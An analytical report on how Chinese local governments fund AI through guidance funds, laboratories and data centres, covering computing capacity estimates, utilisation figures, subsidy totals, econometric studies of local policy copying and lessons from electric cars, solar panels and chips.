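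Stanford APARC's *How China's Debt-Ridden Local Governments Are Rewriting Their Economic Development Playbook* describes localities turning to venture investing as income from land fails. But DiPippo and colleagues point out that the funds relied heavily on land sales and on borrowing by local government companies, and both sources collapsed after 2020. Many localities pledged capital they could not deliver.

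### The clause that keeps money at home

A city that puts public money into a fund usually wants the fund to invest locally in return. DiPippo and colleagues note that local guidance funds must by contract invest in their own jurisdictions, and cite Jiangsu's 2022 rules as an example. A common version of this return clause (*fantou*) sets the minimum local investment as a multiple of the government's contribution. Fund managers can often meet it by persuading a company from elsewhere to open a local subsidiary.

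Suppose that ten cities each sponsor a fund of 1 billion yuan, with 300 million yuan from the city and the rest from other investors. If a clause requires each fund to invest 1.5 times its city's contribution locally, the fund must put 450 million yuan into local companies and can invest the other 550 million anywhere.

Suppose that all ten managers think the best investment in China is a laboratory in Hangzhou. The Hangzhou fund can give it the full 1 billion yuan, and the other nine can add 550 million each, for a total of 5.95 billion. The remaining 4.05 billion yuan has to go to companies in the other nine cities, however weak those companies are. If each clause required the whole fund to be invested locally, the laboratory could raise only 1 billion of the 10 billion yuan.

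The laboratory could get the rest of the money by opening nine subsidiaries, each with an office it did not need. Spreading the money could still be useful if companies in the other cities were trying different ideas, but companies qualify under the clause by location, and nothing in it encourages them to try different ideas.

### What RAND found, and the new rules

According to DiPippo and colleagues, the clauses often directed money to weak local firms instead of stronger ones elsewhere. Poorer provinces had few high-tech companies to invest in, and cities competed to fund the same kinds of chip factories and electric vehicle projects.

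The funds were also too cautious. More than half of the local ones used agreements that required a start-up to buy back the fund's shares if it missed a target for revenue or a stock market listing. Having to repay the money in this way made the investment much like a loan. Funds typically lasted six or seven years, while many companies developing difficult technology need 12 to 15.

A 2023 study of 1,849 funds by Yifan Wei, Yuen Yuen Ang and Nan Jia, cited by DiPippo and colleagues, found that by 2021 only 26% had reached their target size and only about a third had made any investments. There was also corruption, including at the national chip fund, where investigators in 2022 accused senior managers of embezzlement and of steering billions to favoured firms. Yet the first phase of that fund reported a 125% return between 2014 and 2019. Other research that DiPippo and colleagues cite finds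 that guidance funds gave start-ups better access to capital and led to more patents.

In January 2025 the State Council issued guidelines for the whole government fund system, which require provinces to consolidate their funds, check new investments against data on existing capacity and reduce duplication. The guidelines ban hidden borrowing and forced contributions. They also protect managers who did their work properly from blame for a single loss, which should make risky investments easier to approve. They tell localities not to set up funds to attract companies, but only encourage them to lower or drop their return ratios, so that decision stays with the governments that benefit from the return clause.

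In January 2026, the NDRC and three ministries released stricter trial rules. Funds must register and undergo a yearly evaluation of where they invest, and the authorities can respond to poor results with warning letters or cuts to management fees and government capital. DiPippo and colleagues think it is too early to know whether the rules are improving investment decisions. They doubt that supervision alone can fix problems built into the funds' design, such as short fund lives and geographic limits.

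### The national AI fund and local laboratories

The central government has its own AI fund of 60 billion yuan, less than a sixth of what Alibaba said it would spend on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* describes the fund as requiring provinces to put in matching money of their own to get a share. If that were true, the fund would matter a great deal to forecasts of a unified AGI effort, because Beijing could use it to direct local budgets. A one-to-one match would bring another 60 billion yuan under Beijing's influence.

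The evidence is too weak to treat matching as an established rule. For this claim, the American Affairs essay cites only a newspaper story about the fund's plans for early-stage projects, and the essay also repeats the probably mistranslated figure of 10 billion yuan for Hangzhou's compute vouchers. When the fund registered in January 2025, its two partners were the third phase of the national chip fund and a management company in Shanghai, so no province was a partner. The fund might still ask for local money project by project.

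Local governments have also paid for research laboratories intended to be nationally important. The Zhejiang provincial government, Zhejiang University and Alibaba founded Zhejiang Lab in 2017, according to American Affairs. The lab, now in Future Sci-Tech City, leads a project that put computing satellites into orbit in May 2025. Shenzhen's Peng Cheng Laboratory has national laboratory status but receives provincial and city money. Shanghai AI Laboratory, which the city helped set up in 2020, builds large models.

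These laboratories bring together researchers from government, universities and companies, as a unified effort would have to, but each has done so mainly within its own region. Beijing could use them as a starting point for a merger, and their official status would probably make that easier than merging private companies. The local governments that fund them would have reason to object, though, if the researchers moved away.

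### Why the successes are not typical

Hangzhou and Hefei appear in case studies because they did well. A count by the business news outlet Yicai found that 119 of 293 prefecture-level cities named AI in their plans for 2026 to 2030, as reported in *全国500座智算中心* (赛格大道, 2026). If all 119 built a park and only one in ten succeeded, there would still be about a dozen successes for case studies to cover.

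The AI funds and targets that local governments announce may not reflect their actual spending or industrial capacity. Ding describes a $15 billion AI fund in Tianjin that American analysts compared with US federal research spending. Nesta quotes a later assessment that the sum did not appear to be annual, limited to research, or actually spent. Sichuan once set a target for its core AI industry that was twice as high as Beijing's, although Beijing had more than 20 times as many AI firms.

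CSIS's *Location Is Everything* summarises MIT research on 110 industrial parks near major Chinese cities, which gives a better idea of how often parks succeed because it includes ordinary ones. About 70% were associated with higher productivity in the surrounding area, and the other 30% brought no gain or a slight loss. City officials connected to important provincial leaders were more likely to get a park, and parks chosen for political reasons brought smaller benefits. The research covered industrial parks in general, so the success rate for AI parks may be different.

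Case studies are more useful for showing how a cluster developed. In both Hangzhou and Hefei, a strong technology company and an elite university worked alongside the park. Ding also cites a doctoral dissertation on science parks, which found that parks built in places with little technology of their own became "a glorified real estate project" cut off from the local economy. These cases suggest looking for a strong company and university before paying for the buildings, though they can't show that the park added anything to what the company and university would have done without it.

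In *A Tale of Three Cities*, Chen (2026) traces new industries in Hefei, Hangzhou and Tianjin, and argues that industrial policy cannot explain why Hefei and Hangzhou pulled ahead, because all three cities had similar policies. Tianjin fell behind despite its research resources. Chen attributes the difference to whether the local government became willing and able to drive change, either on its leaders' initiative or under pressure from innovative companies. However, the three cities differ in many other ways, and it is easier to recognise a capable government after its investments have paid off.

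## Local data centres: capacity, use and duplication

Many localities have also paid for AI data centres, and reports of idle machines there are the best-known evidence of duplicative investment in Chinese AI. According to 赛格大道, China had more than 500 AI computing centres in operation by June 2026 and nearly 400 more planned or under construction. The article describes over half of the existing centres as idle. It also quotes Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, telling investors that almost no chips in the company's cloud were idle.

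### What 2,185 EFLOPS means

The industry ministry (MIIT) put China's AI computing capacity at 2,185 EFLOPS at the end of June 2026, up 177% in a year. One EFLOPS is a quintillion (10^18) calculations a second. The figure measures what the machines could do at full speed, so it includes idle chips.

A chip's full speed depends on the precision of its calculations. Most AI chips can work with 16-bit numbers or, about twice as fast, with 8-bit numbers. Manufacturers also advertise a "sparse" speed, which is double the ordinary "dense" speed because it assumes that the chip can skip half of the calculations where zeros are involved. The table converts China's total into H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts commonly use as a yardstick.

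| Speed used for the H100 | Teraflops per chip | H100s equal to 2,185 EFLOPS (million) |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, dense | 989 | 2.2 |
| 16-bit, sparse | 1,979 | 1.1 |
| 8-bit, sparse | 3,958 | 0.55 |

Zhou and Tang (2026), in *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS*, report from the government's press conference that the 2,185 EFLOPS figure is in FP16 (16-bit numbers). That rules out 0.55 million, but 1.1 million and 2.2 million both remain possible.

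An independent count of chips supports the higher number. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese buyers imported the equivalent of 460,000 H100s legally, smuggled in 452,000 and bought 904,000 from Chinese manufacturers, for a total of about 1.8 million in China. Most of these sales took place by the end of 2025, when official capacity was 1,590 EFLOPS, equal to 1.6 million H100s at the dense speed or 0.8 million at the sparse speed. Even ChinaTalk's lowest estimates for legal imports and Chinese-made chips total more than 0.9 million, excluding smuggled chips. The official count therefore probably uses dense speeds, unless it omits a large share of the country's chips.

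| Date | Official capacity (EFLOPS) | H100 equivalents, dense (million) | Who published the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | 0.8 | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.6 | National Data Administration |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.2 | MIIT |
| June 2026 | 2,400 | 2.4 | National Institute of Data Development |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 2.6 | China Center for Information Industry Development |

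The first figure comes from a 2025 report by CAICT and the second from the National Data Administration, the central data agency. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported the higher count for June 2026, and Eastmoney's *2030年中国智能算力规模有望冲击10000EFLOPS* (2026) gives the latest count. Figures from two official bodies for the same month therefore differ by about 10%.

Some of the 177% growth may reflect better counting. Growth that fast would mean China added the equivalent of 1.4 million H100s in a year, but ChinaTalk could find only 1.8 million in the whole country. MIIT has also been building an automatic system to monitor the country's computing, which may have counted machines that earlier surveys missed. Even so, capacity is clearly growing fast, and MIIT wants 9,800 EFLOPS by 2030, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026).

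### What the reports of idle centres measured

After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, local governments, state-backed companies and property speculators rushed into AI data centres. They launched more than 500 projects in 2023 and 2024, according to an MIT Technology Review investigation summarised in EMARKETER's *From boom to bust*. More than 150 were running by early 2025, and up to 80% of the new computing resources were reportedly unused.

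Later reports gave similar figures for different measures. The news site Guancha (2026), in *中国算力过剩是个伪命题*, lists five meanings of "utilisation" that the industry uses: the share of racks that hold equipment, the share of machines switched on, how heavily the chips are used, how much useful training they complete, and how much of the computing the owner has sold. A centre can therefore score high on one measure and low on another, for example if its racks are full but it has no customers. Guancha also describes a JPMorgan report which suggested that up to 80% of China's data centres might be idle. That could be a looser version of the earlier estimate, which was for new AI computing, since "data centres" also includes facilities for ordinary websites and storage.

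| Figure | Source | Period | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 80% unused | MIT Technology Review | Early 2025 | Newly built computing resources |
| 20–30% used | Reuters | Not stated | Some data centres |
| About 30% used | Inspur's AI research institute | 2025 | Average use of AI computing centres |
| 36.8% used | CAICT | 2025 | Chip-hours used, as a share of chip-hours available |
| Under 30% | A Tencent Cloud manager | 2026 | Useful output, as a share of advertised speed |
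| 71.4% occupied | MIIT | June 2026 | Racks in use at computing facilities of all kinds |

The Tencent figure is lower than a figure based on idle time alone because it also counts chips running below their advertised speed. *警惕算力泡沫*, a post by the technology blog 科技四少 (2026), explains how the manager, Zhang Jin, calculated it. On average, chips deliver 60% of their advertised speed when they run and carry 50% of a full load, and multiplying the two gives 30%. The blog concludes that 70 yuan of every 100 spent on computing goes to idle machines, but even a fully booked centre would score only 60% on this measure. CAICT considers 40–50% of the advertised speed a good result for a training run.

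CAICT's 36.8% is easier to interpret, but it can't cover the whole country. Centres supplied 3.8 billion chip-hours in 2025, and customers used 1.4 billion of them. A chip running all year provides 8,760 hours, so the total supply equals about 434,000 chips running all year. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese customers had bought almost 1.5 million Nvidia H20 chips alone by April 2025. Unless CAICT counts in units much bigger than a single chip, its figure leaves out most of China's computing. If the missing part is mainly the big technology companies' own clusters, which are busier, average use across the country was higher than 36.8%.

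### Demand in 2026

Demand for AI has since grown enormously. Chinese models processed about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024 and more than 140 trillion in March 2026, according to official figures that 科技四少 cites. Guo Jin (2026), in *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”*, reports that revenue from AI computing rose 130.1% at China Mobile and 95% at China Telecom in the first half of 2026. In November the state newspaper Economic Daily (2026), in *“算力荒”“算力躺”并存怎么破*, described a leading model company that had stopped taking new subscribers because it was running out of computing power.

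This demand has nearly filled the better centres. Guo, an economist at the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, finds that centres with Nvidia or Huawei Ascend chips are almost fully booked, and that some high-end chips still sell for 70% of their original price after five years. The best computing platforms run at 90–95% of capacity, according to 科技四少.

Many local data centres are underused. Among centres with around a thousand chips, Guo puts use at 25–45% in most that are state-owned or in western China, compared with 60–85% in the best. 赛格大道 describes a western park where a new hall for 100,000 Chinese chips had equipment in less than 20% of its racks. Private companies have overbuilt too. The data-centre operator Sinnet installed a record 26,000 racks in 2025, but filled only about 60% of all its racks and lost 759 million yuan.

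It is unclear how far average use has risen, because Guo and the Economic Daily were still quoting the 2025 figure of 36.8% in October and November 2026. Guo contrasts that figure with a 1% vacancy rate in North American data centres, but vacancy measures only space without a tenant, and a tenant's chips can also be idle.

Total capacity is also a poor measure of the shortage. Guo cites a market estimate that China would need about 2,577 EFLOPS of high-end AI computing in 2026. Official capacity passed that by the end of September, yet companies were still short of computing in November, presumably because much of the total was not high-end.

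### Shatian, Jiashan and the counties

Localities are still building data centres. Frank Chen (2026), in *Backlash vs boom*, describes towns and counties winning data-centre investments that might once have gone to major cities. Shatian, a coastal town in the manufacturing city of Dongguan, announced in July 2026 that it would invest 100 billion yuan ($14.7 billion) in a computing park on a barren island by 2030. That is about nine months of Alibaba's planned spending on cloud and AI. Shatian is close to customers, since Dongguan lies between Guangzhou and Shenzhen. But the amount announced can be a poor guide to what opens, as it was for Mentougou's AI park.

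Jiashan, a county in Zhejiang on the border with Shanghai, has opened the first phase of a 5 billion yuan data centre. The first phase has a capacity of 15,000 petaflops, which will double when the centre is complete. That initial capacity equals about 15,000 H100s if the county measured it at the dense 16-bit speed, but fewer than 4,000 if it used the highest advertised speed. Local officials' favourable comparison with American supercomputers means little, because supercomputers are usually ranked on 64-bit calculations, which are much slower.

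Most local projects are smaller. Dong'e, a county in Shandong, planned a 1.5 billion yuan centre, according to 赛格大道, and a rural county in Liaoning has one for image-analysis AI. Zhang and Xu (2026) report that Jiujiang, a city on the Yangtze, subsidises computing and the electricity it uses, and is promoting a centre named after nearby Poyang Lake. The Jiangsu government's *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026) counts 284 data centres with a combined 65.51 EFLOPS of AI computing. That averages the equivalent of about 230 H100s each, though many probably have no AI chips and a few have thousands.

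The city of Beijing had 82,000 petaflops of computing capacity in mid-2026 and planned to pass 130,000 by the end of the year, according to *China, long seen as the world’s factory, is now building AI* (Deng, 2026). The planned increase is more than three times the capacity of Jiashan's first phase, but many of China's leading AI companies are in the city and can use it.

### Guizhou and other specialists

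Guizhou, a poor and mountainous province in the south-west, has no leading AI companies and has specialised in hosting servers for others. It offers cheap hydroelectric power, a mild climate and stable ground. American Affairs reports that the province has more than 50 data centres, with a projected capacity of 190 EFLOPS in 2026. The companies involved include Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and NetEase. The local power company built five substations and 130 dedicated transmission lines to serve one cluster of data centres in Gui'an New Area.

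American Affairs equates Guizhou's 190 EFLOPS of capacity with 47,000 H100s, about a quarter of the computing at xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis. This conversion uses the H100's 8-bit sparse speed. If Guizhou's figure is in dense 16-bit terms, as the national figure probably is, it equals about 192,000 H100s, roughly level with Colossus. The 190 EFLOPS may also include some ordinary computing, which would lower the equivalent number of H100s.

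Guizhou provides land and power that any company can use, and its main customers decide what they need before they install machines, so the province takes less of the risk that nobody will want a particular chip. A small city that buys its own servers has to guess which chips customers will want in three years. Guizhou still takes some of that risk through its public computing centre, but CAICT gives the centre's AI capacity as only 116 petaflops, less than a thousandth of the province's projected total.

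Inner Mongolia, in the north, also specialises in data centres. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) reports that 20 of China's 30 leading private computing companies have moved there, attracted by cheap wind and solar power and natural cooling for almost ten months a year. The regional capital, Hohhot, has 125,000 petaflops of computing capacity, 96% of it for AI (Lian, 2026). Data centres operating or planned in nearby Ulanqab would use about 12.5 gigawatts, but much of that is only planned, and 1.2 gigawatts was online in 2025. Neighbouring cities that both specialise in data centres can duplicate each other's investment as easily as cities that both build AI parks.

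The Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that the current energy plan treats data centres as a source of domestic demand for China's renewable energy, so a remote site may suit Beijing's energy policy even when it does not suit AI developers.

Published figures differ too widely to show how far computing has already moved to specialised regions. The Internet Info Agency report quotes an official as saying that eight national hubs had nearly 90% of AI capacity in June 2026. But by CAICT's figures, the hubs had about 174 EFLOPS in early 2025, equal to 22% of the national total in June 2025. Construction could hardly have raised their share that much in little more than a year, so the later figure probably counts whole provinces around the hubs, including Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong.

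### Why companies do not use the idle machines

A leading AI developer that needs more chips can't easily rent them at a discount from a half-empty centre, mainly because these centres are too small. According to CAICT, training a large general-purpose model from scratch requires a cluster of about 10,000 high-end chips. A centre with 100 petaflops, equal to about 100 H100s, can adapt a smaller model to a particular industry or run a finished one. China had only 52 clusters of at least 10,000 chips in September 2026, up from 42 at the end of 2025.

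Many local centres were meant for training, and their owners expected to rent groups of chips to start-ups building their own models (AIwire, 2025). Many smaller companies gave up training from scratch once they could use DeepSeek's R1 for free. This left centres without their intended customers and too small for the leading laboratories.

Running finished models is a more promising use, and Nvidia's H20 is particularly good at it. But small centres' customers often want a working service rather than bare machines, and the centres may lack staff who can provide one. The Economic Daily describes one project where use stayed low until engineers from the original manufacturer moved in and raised it above 80%. CAICT's examples include a centre in Lichuan, a small city in Hubei, that was more than 80% in use three months after it began offering DeepSeek's models alongside iFlytek's. CAICT chose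 its examples to show good practice, so they are not typical, but they suggest that poor management causes some of the idleness.

The chips themselves are a bigger problem. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips for training when they can get them. Moving a model to an unfamiliar chip takes engineers' time and may fail. Guo finds that this mainly hurts centres with lesser-known Chinese brands, and that many of these centres are idle while Huawei's chips are in demand. A large developer also cannot easily combine ten such centres, because different chips lose much of their efficiency when they work together.

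Cities may buy lesser-known chips because the best ones are scarce. 赛格大道 estimates that China's main producer can make about 2.6 million AI chips a year, against demand for more than 4.2 million. According to Epoch AI, the main limit on Huawei's output for now is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. A city under pressure to open a computing centre can still meet its target by buying chips that few customers want.

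Distance matters less than many Chinese commentators suggest, and is a handicap mainly for western sites with poor connections. Western China has 32.6% of AI capacity but only about 11% of demand, according to Guo, who blames slow connections, with delays of up to 100 milliseconds to Shanghai. That is too slow for a self-driving car, but CAICT allows about 50 milliseconds for a text chatbot and 200 for generating images or video. Signals between the national hubs already take about 20 milliseconds, and models can be trained even further away. Inner Mongolia is within 5 milliseconds of Beijing.

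### Who controls the computing

Guo gives market shares for three of the four types of operator in CAICT's classification. The three national telecoms companies have 28%, public cloud companies such as Alibaba and Tencent have 25%, and specialised computing companies have 22%. That should leave 25% for the fourth type, platforms owned by local governments. Guo does not define "market share", which could refer to capacity or revenue.

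If the shares do refer to capacity, ChinaTalk's chip count gives rough amounts. ChinaTalk also estimates that Chinese companies can use about 1 million H100 equivalents in other countries, mostly in South-East Asia. For simplicity, the table assigns all of these to the cloud companies, although some smaller firms also rent abroad.

| Operator | Share inside China | H100 equivalents inside China (million) | Share including computing abroad |
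|---|---|---|---|
| Telecoms companies | 28% | 0.51 | 18% |
| Large cloud and technology companies | 25% | 0.45 | 52% |
| Specialised computing companies | 22% | 0.40 | 14% |
| Local government platforms | 25% | 0.45 | 16% |

The true local share is probably smaller, because market share figures may leave out the clusters that technology companies build for their own use. Figures based on racks or rated capacity also give too much weight to weak chips. Localities probably control somewhere between a tenth and a quarter of the computing inside China. The large technology companies control at least a quarter of it, and probably about half of all the computing Chinese developers can use.

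A local government has some influence over a technology company's data centre even without owning it, because the data centre needs local land and electricity. The central government owns the three telecoms companies, so it has more direct control over their 28% share than over any city's machines.

These estimates also give an upper limit on how much the idle local centres could be holding back AI development. If local platforms have 0.45 million H100 equivalents and use 25–45% of them, between 0.25 and 0.34 million are idle. That is roughly a tenth of the 2.8 million that Chinese developers can use at home and abroad. In practice, a laboratory would gain less computing than this, because the chips are scattered over many sites and no centre always runs at full capacity.

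## Whether local subsidy races pay off: statistical studies and earlier industries

Idle data centres are the most visible cost of local competition. Judging whether the competition pays off also requires knowing what companies would have done without the subsidies, and there is little evidence on this for AI. Most of what economists know comes from research on Chinese industrial policy in general and on earlier industries in which local governments competed in similar ways.

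### How much money reaches companies

China does not publish its spending on industrial policy by purpose. DiPippo and colleagues therefore added up the subsidies that 5,377 non-financial companies on mainland stock exchanges disclose in their accounts. The total rose from about 80 billion yuan in 2013 to a peak of about 240 billion in 2022, then fell to 182 billion in 2025. As a share of the companies' revenue, subsidies peaked at 0.46% in 2020 and fell to 0.29% in 2025. Industrial and IT companies took the largest cuts in 2024, probably because local governments were short of money, though officials may also have been reacting to excess capacity.

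Tax breaks followed a similar path, falling from about 367 billion yuan in 2022 to 308 billion in 2025. DiPippo and colleagues calculate them by comparing the tax companies paid with what they would have owed at the standard 25% rate. Tax breaks measured this way shrink when profits do, so part of the fall could be due to lower profits rather than less generous governments.

These figures leave out leading AI developers such as DeepSeek, which is privately owned, and Alibaba and Tencent, which list their shares outside the mainland. They also leave out subsidies that governments pay to buyers. Central funding for trade-ins of old cars, appliances and other goods doubled from 150 billion yuan in 2024 to 300 billion in 2025, an increase more than twice as large as the fall in subsidies to listed companies since 2022. Support for industry has therefore partly shifted from companies to buyers,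 but the decline in local support looks real because Beijing pays about nine-tenths of the trade-in money.

Estimates of total spending vary widely. CSIS, a Washington think tank, estimated at least 1.7% of GDP in 2019, while researchers at the International Monetary Fund estimated about 4% for 2023. The higher estimate includes the value of cheap loans and land, and assumes that unlisted companies receive subsidies at the same rate as listed ones. This assumption may overstate what unlisted companies receive. DiPippo and colleagues cite a study in which listed companies received 30–50% of all subsidies to industrial firms between 2007 and 2013.

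### What happens when cities copy one another

In *Decoding China's Industrial Policies*, Fang, Li and Lu (2025) used language models to identify about 770,000 industrial policies in more than 3 million government documents from 2000 to 2022, and to record which industries each policy supported and how. They then matched the policies with company registrations and tax records.

The policies raised subsidies to firms in a supported industry by about 6% on average, and raised their chance of having long-term debt by 2.3 percentage points. The effects on existing firms were smaller, at 1.8% and 1.1 percentage points, which suggests that new firms got much of the help. More firms also entered the supported industries, but entry began to rise a year before the policies appeared, either because entrepreneurs expected them or because officials chose industries that were already growing quickly.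 Productivity gains were short-lived.

To study copying, Fang and colleagues ranked 330 cities by when each began to support a given industry. They then estimated an equation of this form:

outcome = β₁ × policy + β₂ × policy × order + other factors.

"Policy" equals 1 in a year when the city supports the industry and 0 otherwise. "Order" runs from almost 0 for the first city to 1 for the last. The effect of a policy is therefore about β₁ in the first city and β₁ + β₂ in the last, and a negative β₂ means later cities gain less.

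The study found that newly registered firms brought less capital to later cities than to pioneering ones. Later cities also seemed to attract fewer new firms, but that difference was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. They may have attracted nearly as many firms as the pioneering cities, but smaller ones. Revenue and profits rose at firms in the pioneering cities, but rose less or fell at firms in later cities.

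Fang and colleagues suggest that too many firms had entered by then, and that late cities also copied badly. These cities were less likely to choose industries in which they already had an advantage. They relied more on simple tools such as cash subsidies and cheap land, and less on research support or building clusters. Their mix of tools was also closer to that of the governments above them.

The industry's age is another possible explanation. The equation accounts for lasting differences between cities and for good and bad years in the whole economy, but not for changes within a particular industry. If solar profits are falling everywhere by the time the two-hundredth city joins in, that city's results will look poor even if it copied well. The equation can also make subsidies look better than they are, because drawing a firm away from a neighboring city counts as a success even though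 China as a whole gains nothing.

*Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2025) traces 115,679 policies of all kinds between 2004 and 2020 and finds that 82% of those in city governments' portfolios had started locally. After 2013, the year after Xi Jinping became party leader, the share of top-down policies rose by 40%, and local governments began to replicate the details of central policies more than twice as closely. At the same time, the Party went from promoting officials who pioneered new policies to favouring those who carried out Beijing's.

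In their data, officials competing for the same promotion were less likely to adopt each other's policies, since a successful copy would make the rival who invented the policy look good. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that ambitious mayors simply imitate their neighbours, and it suggests that much of the similarity among recent local plans comes from Beijing. Fang and colleagues also find that cities followed the central government's choice of industries much more closely after 2013, but they still count competition between regions among the causes of similarity. Both findings may be right, because two cities can back the same industry without using the same policy.

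Luo and colleagues also found that industrial policies from Beijing suited local conditions less well, judging by a city's existing supply chains and where private firms already wanted to invest. Better-suited policies did more to raise output, patents and exports. They roughly estimated that centralisation did more harm through poor fit than good by helping policies spread. This estimate does not settle whether centralisation is better for frontier AI, where the main argument for it is the size of each project.

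Both studies rely on government documents. *Industrial policy and technology linkages* (Schindowski, Zenglein and Groenewegen-Lau, 2026) points out that national schemes often fall under abstract slogans and refer to or extend one another. There may therefore be much less new policy than the number of documents suggests.

### Counting AI policies to measure the effect of AI

Two other studies examine specifically whether AI makes firms more innovative or productive. This is hard to establish by comparing firms that use AI with firms that do not, because well-run firms might adopt AI and also grow faster for other reasons.

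Economists often deal with this problem by using an instrumental variable, something that pushes some firms towards AI but affects their results in no other way. Both studies use the number of AI policies in the firm's province. In its simplest form, the method divides the change in results associated with an extra policy by the associated change in AI use. If an extra policy raises AI use by 2 points on some scale and sales by 1%, the method attributes a 0.5% rise in sales to each point of AI use. But if the same policy also lowered the firm's rent, the method wrongly attributes to AI some sales that came from the lower rent.

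Wang and Wu (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Lean Startup Method, and Product Innovations*, collected 3,231 AI policies and followed about 1,800 Chinese start-ups from 2011 to 2020. They measured each firm's AI capability from its job advertisements, social media posts and press coverage. In an ordinary comparison, a rise of one standard deviation in AI capability was associated with one more software copyright the next year at software firms, which averaged nine copyrights, and about four more trademarks at firms making physical products, which averaged about 60. The estimates rose to two copyrights and 20 trademarks when they used the policies and news of AI adoption in the same industry as instruments for AI capability. AI did little for start-ups that showed no sign of testing their products on customers.

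Zeng, Wang and Sun (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity*, used data on 1,343 policies and more than 3,000 listed firms from 2016 to 2022 to test whether AI helps more in fields that are readier for it. A field is readier if its patents already combine AI with the field's own technology. In the ordinary comparison, a one-point rise in a firm's AI index was associated with about 3% less revenue per employee in the least ready fields and almost no change in the most ready ones.

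The results with the instrument are hard to believe. Taken literally, the same one-point rise would cut revenue per employee by about 69% in the least ready fields and 12% in the most ready. The advantage of being in a ready field is also 10 to 20 times larger than in the ordinary estimates. Zeng and colleagues take this as a sign that the true effects are larger than they first appear. A more likely explanation is that the policies barely predict AI use. One more point on their policy measure raises the AI index by only 0.02, and the method divides by that number, which multiplies any error by 50. If policies raised revenue by just 1% through some other route, the estimated effect of AI would be off by about 50 percentage points. The instrument scores about 8 on a standard test of strength, and researchers usually want at least 10. Wang and Wu's instruments score above 600, so their study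 does not have this weakness.

Both studies have a deeper problem if policies follow industrial strength. Fang and colleagues found that cities tend to support industries in which they are already strong. Suppose Beijing's AI laboratories expand and the city responds with ten new AI policies. Local start-ups hire engineers from the laboratories and release more products. Policies and products then increase together, even if the policies achieved nothing. Comparing each firm with its own past accounts for Beijing's permanent advantages, but not for a boom that is still going on.

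Both studies tested whether the policies also predicted better results at firms that did not use AI, and found no such link. This makes a general boom in the local economy an unlikely explanation. The test cannot rule out a boom confined to AI, because firms that do not use AI would gain little from a growing supply of AI engineers.

Even with a perfect instrument, the two studies would only measure what AI does for firms. Neither compares the gains with what governments spent, so neither can show whether the subsidies were worth paying. Their more modest finding, that AI seems to help only firms with suitable working methods or in suitable fields, can still help a city decide whom to subsidise. A voucher that any local company can claim will go partly to firms that gain nothing from it.

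### When a compute subsidy is worth its cost

Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, approach the question with a mathematical model of one company that owns a large AI model and two that adapt the AI model for customers, as legal software firms do. The owner first sets its prices for adapting and running the AI model. The other two companies then each decide how much of their own data to use in training, and finally set prices for their products. More data improves the product, but each extra unit of data costs more than the last.

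In Qian and colleagues' model, a company that uses an amount of data V pays c_F × V² for computing and c_V × V² for preparing the data. The government refunds a share x of the computing cost. They call this subsidy cost-effective if consumers gain more than the government spends. They prove that the subsidy always benefits consumers, but that it can be cost-effective only if c_F + 2c_V is below a threshold and x is below a maximum rate.

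The threshold is complicated in general, but the model's equations give a threshold of exactly 1 if the two companies sell in separate markets. The table uses c_V = 0.3, with low computing costs (c_F = 0.2, for a total of 0.8) and high ones (c_F = 0.9, for a total of 1.5), all in arbitrary units.

| Computing cost | Share refunded | Gain to consumers | Cost to government | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
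| Low | 25% | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| Low | 50% | 1.28 | 1.25 | 0.03 |
| Low | 75% | 2.92 | 3.33 | −0.42 |
| High | 25% | 0.11 | 0.19 | −0.07 |
| High | 50% | 0.35 | 0.74 | −0.40 |

When computing is expensive, a refund leads companies to use only a little more data, and the government mostly pays for computing they would have bought anyway. Yet this is when cities have the strongest reason to offer vouchers. As computing gets cheaper, subsidies that used to lose money can become worthwhile. But data preparation counts double in the threshold for a worthwhile subsidy, so cheap chips may not be enough for a hospital with disorganised records. To prepare data for adapting a model, the information company Thomson Reuters reportedly spent 4,000 hours refining 30,000 legal questions.

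The result also depends on leaving out companies' profits. In the high-cost case with a 25% refund, profits rise by about 0.16, so including them turns the net loss of 0.07 into a gain of about 0.09. A city would probably count profits, because they bring in tax, and care less about consumers who live elsewhere. The model's test could therefore give the wrong answer, in either direction, about whether a subsidy benefits the city that pays for it.

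The model applies best to vouchers for adapting existing AI models. It does not cover training a frontier AI model from scratch, and it has only one government, so no city can outbid another.

### Electric cars, solar panels and chips

Localities competed to build all three of these industries before they competed over AI. The table shows the rough scale, but its rows are not strictly comparable because the available counts cover different things.

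| Industry | Entrants | Public money | Failures | Surviving leaders | Time to consolidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric cars | About 500 registered makers in 2019; 129 brands on sale in 2024 | About $231 billion, 2009–2023 | WM Motor, HiPhi, Neta | BYD, Geely, Leapmotor | Unfinished more than 15 years after subsidies began |
| Solar panels | About 300 cities with a solar industry in 2012 | Over $40 billion of state bank credit lines around 2010 | LDK, Suntech's main subsidiary | JinkoSolar, Trina, LONGi | About three years from 2011, then a second glut from 2023 |
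| Chips | 736 design firms in 2015; 3,626 in 2024 | About 687 billion yuan in three phases of the national chip fund | HSMC, Tacoma Nanjing | SMIC, YMTC, CXMT | Unfinished more than ten years after the fund began |

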